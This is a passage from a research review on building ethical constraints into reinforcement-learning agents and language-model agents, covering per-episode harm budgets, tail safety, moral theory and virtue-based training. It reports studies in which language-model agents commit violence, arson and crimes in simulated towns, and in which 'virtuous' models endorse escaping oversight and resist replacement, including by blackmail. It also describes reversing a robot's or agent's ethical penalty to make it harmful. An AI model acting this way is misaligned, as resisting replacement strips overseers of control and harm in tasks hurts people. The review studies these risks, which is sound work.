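Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) argue in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that the proposed ethical, legal and safety frameworks for AI all require an agent to weigh several factors that may conflict. These frameworks can be written as utility functions, but not all of them can be written as weighted sums. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), members of the same group replied to four researchers who had argued that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence.

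The Craftax study supports the objection to weighted sums, because a budget for each episode is a reasonable ethical standard that no weighted sum can express. The per-episode agent still learned from a single reward at each step, the change in its utility, so the study does not show that an agent must learn from several rewards. A single reward was possible because the agent's observation included a record of the episode so far, as in the earlier example of an insurer that must remember its past prices. Keeping task points and violations separate helps a designer state the standard, and the program can then turn them into one reward.

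Relying on that record has a practical drawback, because an agent whose policy depends on its past rewards still needs to receive rewards after training ends, as Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. In their example, an agent receives 4 points towards one of two aims, chosen by chance, and then decides which aim gets 4 more. Its utility is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that can see its earlier reward always scores 4, while one that can't chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2.

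In Craftax, the per-episode agent needs a signal for whether it has already killed. The game can keep providing that signal, but on a real farm somebody would have to keep the detector running. An agent trained with a fixed penalty doesn't need the signal. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to estimate the missing rewards, and using it during the agent's training as well. In a longer version of their example, an agent that expects never to see its rewards does best on a different route, which always scores 3.

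### Harm on several timescales

The strictness of a per-episode budget also depends on where an episode begins and ends. A limit of one killing per episode is much stricter if an episode lasts a year than if it lasts five minutes, and many agents in open environments would run continuously, without separate episodes. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's a matter of timescale* that a single problem can involve harm at individual steps, over an episode and over many episodes, and that existing methods handle only one of these at a time.

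They illustrate this with three workers who share three jobs involving a toxic substance. On average, the worst job gives the most skilled worker a dose of 17.5 a day and the others 28 and 56. Harm rises steeply around a daily dose of 25, so the most skilled worker should do this job. But 30 days of it would total 525, and harm from a month's exposure rises around 400, so the others have to take turns. A schedule that considers only one timescale will miss one of these harms. Similarly, an agent that kills one cow per episode stays within its budget for each episode but gradually wipes out a herd.

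### When the worst episodes stay bad

Robotics researchers have found the same weakness in average limits, which *SteinGate* (2026) describes as letting many safe runs offset rare catastrophes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how bad those rare runs are in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. They called a policy safe if its worst 10% of episodes had an average cost of no more than 25, the budget for each episode.

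The first tests covered five common methods on tasks in which a robot must reach targets without touching hazards. In the worst tenth of episodes, safety costs averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. In one task, constrained policy optimisation met the usual standard with an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter method, but none solved the problem. One shows the agent how much of its budget remains and replaces its reward with a penalty once the budget is gone. That last method resembles the per-episode method in Craftax, and Singh and colleagues say they would like to add a hard budget of this sort as a comparison. In the navigation tasks, stronger constraints drove the return towards zero, while the worst episodes stayed far over budget.

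Tasks in which simulated animals and walkers had to keep below a speed limit were much easier. Several methods kept even the worst episodes within budget and still earned high returns. In single-seed tests, training a Lagrangian agent with a lower limit than the real one was enough. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a method can control the worst episodes only when safe, high-return episodes are common. In one navigation task, only 7% of their method's episodes were safe. They don't claim to have proved this, because the tasks that went well all involved speed limits and those that went badly all involved navigation.

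If they are right, the success in Craftax may depend a lot on the dilemma chosen. An agent that never kills can still earn 84% of the unconstrained return, and it presumably kills few creatures by accident, since killing one requires attacking it. A per-episode utility might do much worse in a world where almost every useful action risks harming somebody.

### Language models in simulated worlds

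Other recent tests put language models into simulated worlds without training them there, so the results show how existing models behave under different instructions but not which training method works best.

The environment closest to Craftax is *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), in which nine models drive tractors on a farm. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually takes 2 units. Every tractor has enough fuel to go around all the animals. The models almost never hit rocks, which damage the tractor, so they understood the controls.

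The instructions listed moral conduct as one of three things the team would be scored on, but did not mention animals. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals it met, while GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8%. Terra also delivered the most crops, so sparing animals did not stop it from harvesting well. Without the moral instruction, all six reasoning models with comparable results drove over more than 84% of the animals, and Terra drove over every animal it met.

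The instruction was also much less effective without its four points about how the tractor works. When Brazilek and colleagues removed them, Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 18% to about 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39% to about 4%. Replacing the points with unrelated text of the same length did not restore the rates, so length was not the cause. The moral instruction also did not reduce theft of the neighbour's corn, perhaps because the game never presented theft as a separate choice. A constraint or penalty on deaths during training would at least not depend on such wording, although nobody has compared the two approaches on this farm.

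*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) uses a harsher dilemma, in which agents need power to survive and can get it through forbidden actions that harm humans. Even in its scarcest setting, all the agents can survive by sharing a battery equally, so they never have to harm anyone.

Larger worlds allow more kinds of misconduct, but their results are harder to interpret. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that neither a separate observer agent nor a manual check of some logs found any cheating. These checks covered cheating and exploiting the wording of the task, but not how the agents treated the game's animals.

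In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed groups of ten agents in simulated towns for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools, could vote on new laws, and had explicit rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. The towns differed only in the language models that ran the agents. Ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents committed no recorded crimes and all survived. Ten Grok 4.1 Fast agents turned to violence and arson, and all died within four days. Ten Gemini 3 Flash agents survived, but the number of crimes they committed kept rising.

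Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same broad pattern, though they give detailed figures for only one run of each. Some models behaved differently in a mixed town than among copies of themselves, so a test of one agent alone may not predict how it behaves in a group. Crime counts could also be misleading, since the GPT-5-mini agents committed very few crimes but never voted, failed to coordinate and all died before the 15 days ended.

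## Is an agent that avoids violations an ethical agent?

In Craftax, the strictest agents that Singh and colleagues trained killed almost no harmless animals. The animals are equally safe whatever caused this behaviour, but many philosophers think that ethical conduct also requires acting for the right reasons. The cause also matters in practice, because it may determine what an agent does when its situation changes.

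### Four kinds of moral judgement

Knoks and Slavkovik approach the question through metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral standards have in common with other standards. In their example, four kinds of judgement apply to a person's choice between buying a plane ticket and giving the money to Doctors Without Borders.

| Category | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
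| Right and wrong | Actions | Giving the money is right |
| Good and bad | Actions or outcomes, by degree | Giving is better than buying the ticket |
| Fitting and unfitting | Responses to a situation | Giving because people are dying is fitting |
| Reasons for and against | Facts that favour or oppose an action | People are dying, which favours giving |

Someone who gives the money because most doctors have brown eyes, or to look generous, performs the same action but does not respond fittingly. Counting violations can't reveal this difference.

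Rewards resemble good and bad more than right and wrong. In Knoks and Slavkovik's account, every action is either right or wrong, with no degrees. Goodness has degrees and a neutral point, and so does reward, which can be −10, 0 or 3.5. Suppose a starving agent gains 30 points by killing a cow and loses 10 as a penalty. The killing counts as good on balance because the total is +20, but a prohibition normally still applies when breaking it brings a net gain.

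A reward could also represent a reason for or against an action, but reasons come in different kinds and several can apply at once. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and see a child drowning on the way. Saving the child is right, but the promise still counts, which is why you owe your friend an apology. If the rescue earns 100 points and the broken promise loses 5, the agent receives 95. A slightly less important rescue that broke no promise could earn the same reward, so the total doesn't indicate whether anyone deserves an apology.

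Knoks and Slavkovik want a separate reward function for morality, and they call an action morally right if it belongs to a policy with the highest moral return. The starving agent acts wrongly by this test, because the 30 points no longer count. But the test also counts anything short of the moral best as wrong. In the public civility game, pushing rubbish aside without hitting anyone would be wrong because using the bin earns more praise, although Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues meant it to be permissible. A constraint is closer to the everyday idea of a prohibition, since a policy either meets it or doesn't.

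### Three designs under this test

One of the three designs that Knoks and Slavkovik examine, Abel and colleagues' model, has a clear moral standard, the "true" ethical utility. Knoks and Slavkovik object that its agent acts morally only incidentally, because it maximises expected reward. This is unconvincing, since the only reward in the Cake or Death example is the ethical one, and an agent that doesn't know which utility is correct has to rely on expectations. Their point that the agent has no aim except acting morally is stronger, because most designers want an agent that also does a job.

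Noothigattu and colleagues' Pac-Man fails the test, because its learned reward isn't purely moral.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues come out best. Where their earlier work searched for a sufficient ethical weight, a 2026 version gives each value its own reward and ranks the values, which leaves room for different kinds of moral reason. Knoks and Slavkovik have two objections:

- The ranking never changes, but a promise that matters less than a child's life may matter more than somebody's minor inconvenience.
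- The ranking includes "achievement", the agent's own task, as an ethical value. It can't come first, but it may come above other values, so the agent sometimes learns to put its task before morality.

They would put achievement last. With an exact ranking, that brings back the self-driving car that never leaves its garage.

This analysis clarifies what people mean when they call an agent moral, but a design can do well on it even if its ethical standard is terrible. In Cake or Death, for example, the standard can favour killing.

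### Habits instead of rules

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) starts from virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that puts character ahead of rules and outcomes. The paper treats a virtue as a stable habit that lasts when incentives, partners or surroundings change. An agent that is honest in this sense would stay honest after someone began rewarding it for lying.

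They argue that rules often fail in ambiguous or changing situations because designers have to write them in advance, and that an agent can comply without forming any habit, as a shielded agent may. They also argue that single rewards hide conflicts between values and encourage agents to exploit the proxy.

Training on a reward can produce habits of a sort, though, since the strictest Craftax agents still spared the animals when violations no longer affected the reward. But those agents were no longer being trained. If training resumed without the penalty, they would probably learn to kill again, and Ghasemi and Crowley want a virtue to survive that kind of change.

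Their roadmap has four parts:

- Agents could learn from others whose conduct is imperfect but partly ethical.
- Separate rewards for separate values would keep conflicts visible, with limits on harm.
- Training could pull an agent's policy towards that of a role model.
- Designers could draw on more ethical traditions. The Daoist idea of *wu-wei*, for example, might become a preference for small, reversible interventions.

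The paper also sketches an agent that first filters out actions forbidden by firm rules, then chooses between a virtue-based policy and one that aims for the best outcomes. It suggests testing for virtue by reversing an agent's incentives or swapping its partners. It reports no experiments and leaves open whether such an agent would still reduce ethics to a single reward.

Researchers have already tested the role-model idea, under the name affinity-based reinforcement learning. The agent maximises

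$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L, \qquad L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(\pi(a_j) - \pi_0(a_j)\big)^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of actions, $\pi_0$ is the role model's policy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. If the role model chooses three options with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the agent with 0.32, 0.05 and 0.63, then $L$ is about 0.17. With $\lambda = 5$, the agent loses about 0.8 points. In an early test based on the game *Papers, Please*, in which an immigration officer may take bribes, a stronger pull made the agent choose the honest action about as often as its role model.

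In *Fog of Love*, Vishwanath and Omlin (2026) tried a larger problem, a simplified board game about a couple. In each of 100 scenes, both players choose among three options that may raise or lower traits such as gentleness and sincerity. Each player has target scores for some traits, and both must reach 30 points of relationship satisfaction, which tends to rise when they choose the same option.

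Ordinary agents achieved 39% of their goals. Pairs trained with an affinity for one trait each achieved 58–63%. They reached their targets for the favoured traits 98–99% of the time, while ordinary agents did so about half the time. However, pairs that leaned towards option 1 in every scene, whatever it contained, achieved 68% of their goals, because choosing alike raises satisfaction. The overall success rate is therefore a poor measure of virtue.

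The targets can also be negative, so an agent with a gentleness target of −3 succeeds by being harsh. Vishwanath and Omlin call these traits virtues only in a functional sense. They showed that affinities can instil a chosen trait, but did not change the incentives after training to see whether the trait lasted.

Lasting values may also be hard to correct. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained language models on answers rewritten to fit different sets of principles. The "virtuous" models were good at refusing harmful requests, but they more often endorsed gaining power or escaping human oversight. They also resisted more when told their organisation planned to replace or restrict them. Models trained to be subordinate resisted less but were easier to misuse.

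The title overstates the evidence. The virtuous principles explicitly called for autonomy and self-worth, and one measure of resistance counted both blackmail and asking for reconsideration. Principles that put more emphasis on humility might produce a different result.

### Does it matter why an agent avoids harm?

Many engineers would reply that people need protection from harm, whatever the agent's reasons. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) argues that before using a language model for morally sensitive work, people should establish that it behaves acceptably, but they don't have to show that it understands morality. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a car's path doesn't reveal whether the car recognised a dilemma, let alone deliberated about it. On this view, moral and legal responsibility stays with the people who build and use the system.

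Requiring an ethical agent to do more than avoid violations may also set an impossible standard. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that weak definitions of "having an ethics" include things nobody would normally call ethics, while strong ones may exclude every existing machine. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites a less sceptical view from Semler, who argues that AI systems may be able to understand moral concepts and respond to moral reasons.

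The engineering reply is convincing where designers can test every situation that matters. If a warehouse robot only has to stay out of a marked area, nobody needs to know why it does so. In an open environment, designers have to predict how an agent will behave in situations they never tested, and its reasons for avoiding violations are useful evidence for those predictions.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance (producing appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them because of morally relevant considerations). According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the researchers think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) draws a comparison with mathematics, where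 a program that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes numbers larger.

Suppose one Craftax agent has learned to avoid anything shaped like a cow, and another has learned to avoid actions that kill animals. Both spare every cow. If the designers add goats, the first agent may kill them, while the second has some chance of sparing them. This difference matters even if neither agent is conscious. Researchers can test for it by changing one feature at a time, such as an animal's shape, and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

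*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) also considers new cases. It proposes crediting a system with its own morality if the system responds to them in novel ways, develops principles that nobody supplied, and influences people's moral behaviour. But people might reject those principles. As *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) warns, an artificial moral agent is not guaranteed to share our values.

### Why inferred values may leave an agent unaccountable

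*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) applies a similar argument to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from people's behaviour. An agent trained this way may learn which actions to take without learning the reasons for them.

They argue that people judge an action partly by its intention, the reasons for it, the norms involved and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. For example, someone who opens a fire hydrant during a drought may want to put out a fire or to cool down children in a heat wave, and emergency water restrictions may apply. The movement is the same in both cases, but a bystander needs to know the reason to decide whether to help or object.

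In another example, a shop sells a trinket for $30 that is worth $60 to the agent. The agent loses 100 points if it is caught stealing the trinket. If the probability of getting caught is $p$, the agent earns 30 points by buying and an average of $60 - 100p$ by stealing, ignoring a small penalty for time. A selfish agent therefore steals when $p$ is below about 30%. Arnold and colleagues note that an agent that learns from this thief will learn to steal.

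Behaviour that looks honest can also mislead a learner. If $p$ is 50%, the selfish agent pays, as an honest one would. A learner that watches only this shop can't tell whether the agent is honest or afraid of getting caught, and those motives lead to different behaviour in a shop where nobody checks.

An inferred reward also contains no explicit norm that people could inspect or change after a mistake. Arnold and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid, in which the designer states norms in logic and the agent maximises reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. The agent could then cite the norm it followed, and people could correct it in ordinary language. The norm itself might still need justifying, and Dargasz's reason-based shield goes a little further by linking each duty to a fact, for example that someone is drowning.

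An agent can also follow the wording of a norm while defeating its purpose. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, later argued that agents must learn the spirit of a norm as well as its wording, which requires common-sense inference in addition to data. Alcaraz's taxi had a valid exception for every fast step, but it had waited until evening so that it could drive fast. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little have an agent learn from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted. This gives the agent explicit rules, but demonstrations alone may not show what a rule is for.

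Unlike the agents Arnold and colleagues had in mind, language models can state reasons for their actions, but a stated reason may not be what produced the action.

### When the same machinery causes harm

An agent that can predict harm well enough to prevent it can also use those predictions to cause it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two humanoid robots. One stood in for a human who had to choose between two buttons on the floor, and the other was an assistant that knew which button was correct.

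About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. It predicted where both robots would end up and gave each of them a score

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}},$$

where $d$ is the predicted distance in metres from the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button and almost 1 a metre away. Changing one line of code, which set whose score counted, produced three different robots.

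| Robot | What it maximises | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Pointed out the correct button when the human headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the correct button itself, sometimes blocking the human |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Pointed out the wrong button when the human headed for the correct one |

The experiment demonstrates a possibility but provides little evidence of how people would react, because the robot playing the human always followed the assistant's pointing. A person would probably stop trusting an assistant that kept making them lose.

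Vanderelst and Winfield discuss three ways this could happen outside a laboratory. A manufacturer might build in behaviour that exploits customers, though ethical standards and fear of scandal would discourage this. A user or engineer might choose harmful settings, so they suggest fixing the ethical rules where neither can change them. Hackers might alter the rules across a whole fleet of cars. Encryption would make such an attack harder, and each robot could also check its rules with a secure server and switch off its explicit ethics if the check fails. Since determined hackers could still steal the keys, they also want regulation, and they seriously doubt that safety-critical robots should make explicit ethical decisions at all.

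Most of the danger would remain even if an agent had no ethical rules. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid hitting them, and an attacker could misuse those predictions whether or not the car has ethical rules. Vanderelst and Winfield are more convincing when they say that a small, explicit set of rules is an easy target. Separating an agent's ethics from the rest of the system makes them easier to inspect and correct, but also easier to reverse.

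An attacker could reverse some penalties for immoral actions faster than others, depending on the agent's design. Hendrycks and colleagues' text-game agent subtracted 10 from the value of any action its filter classified as immoral. Changing that minus to a plus would make the agent prefer those actions immediately. If an agent used the penalty only during training, reversing it would have no effect until somebody trained the agent again.
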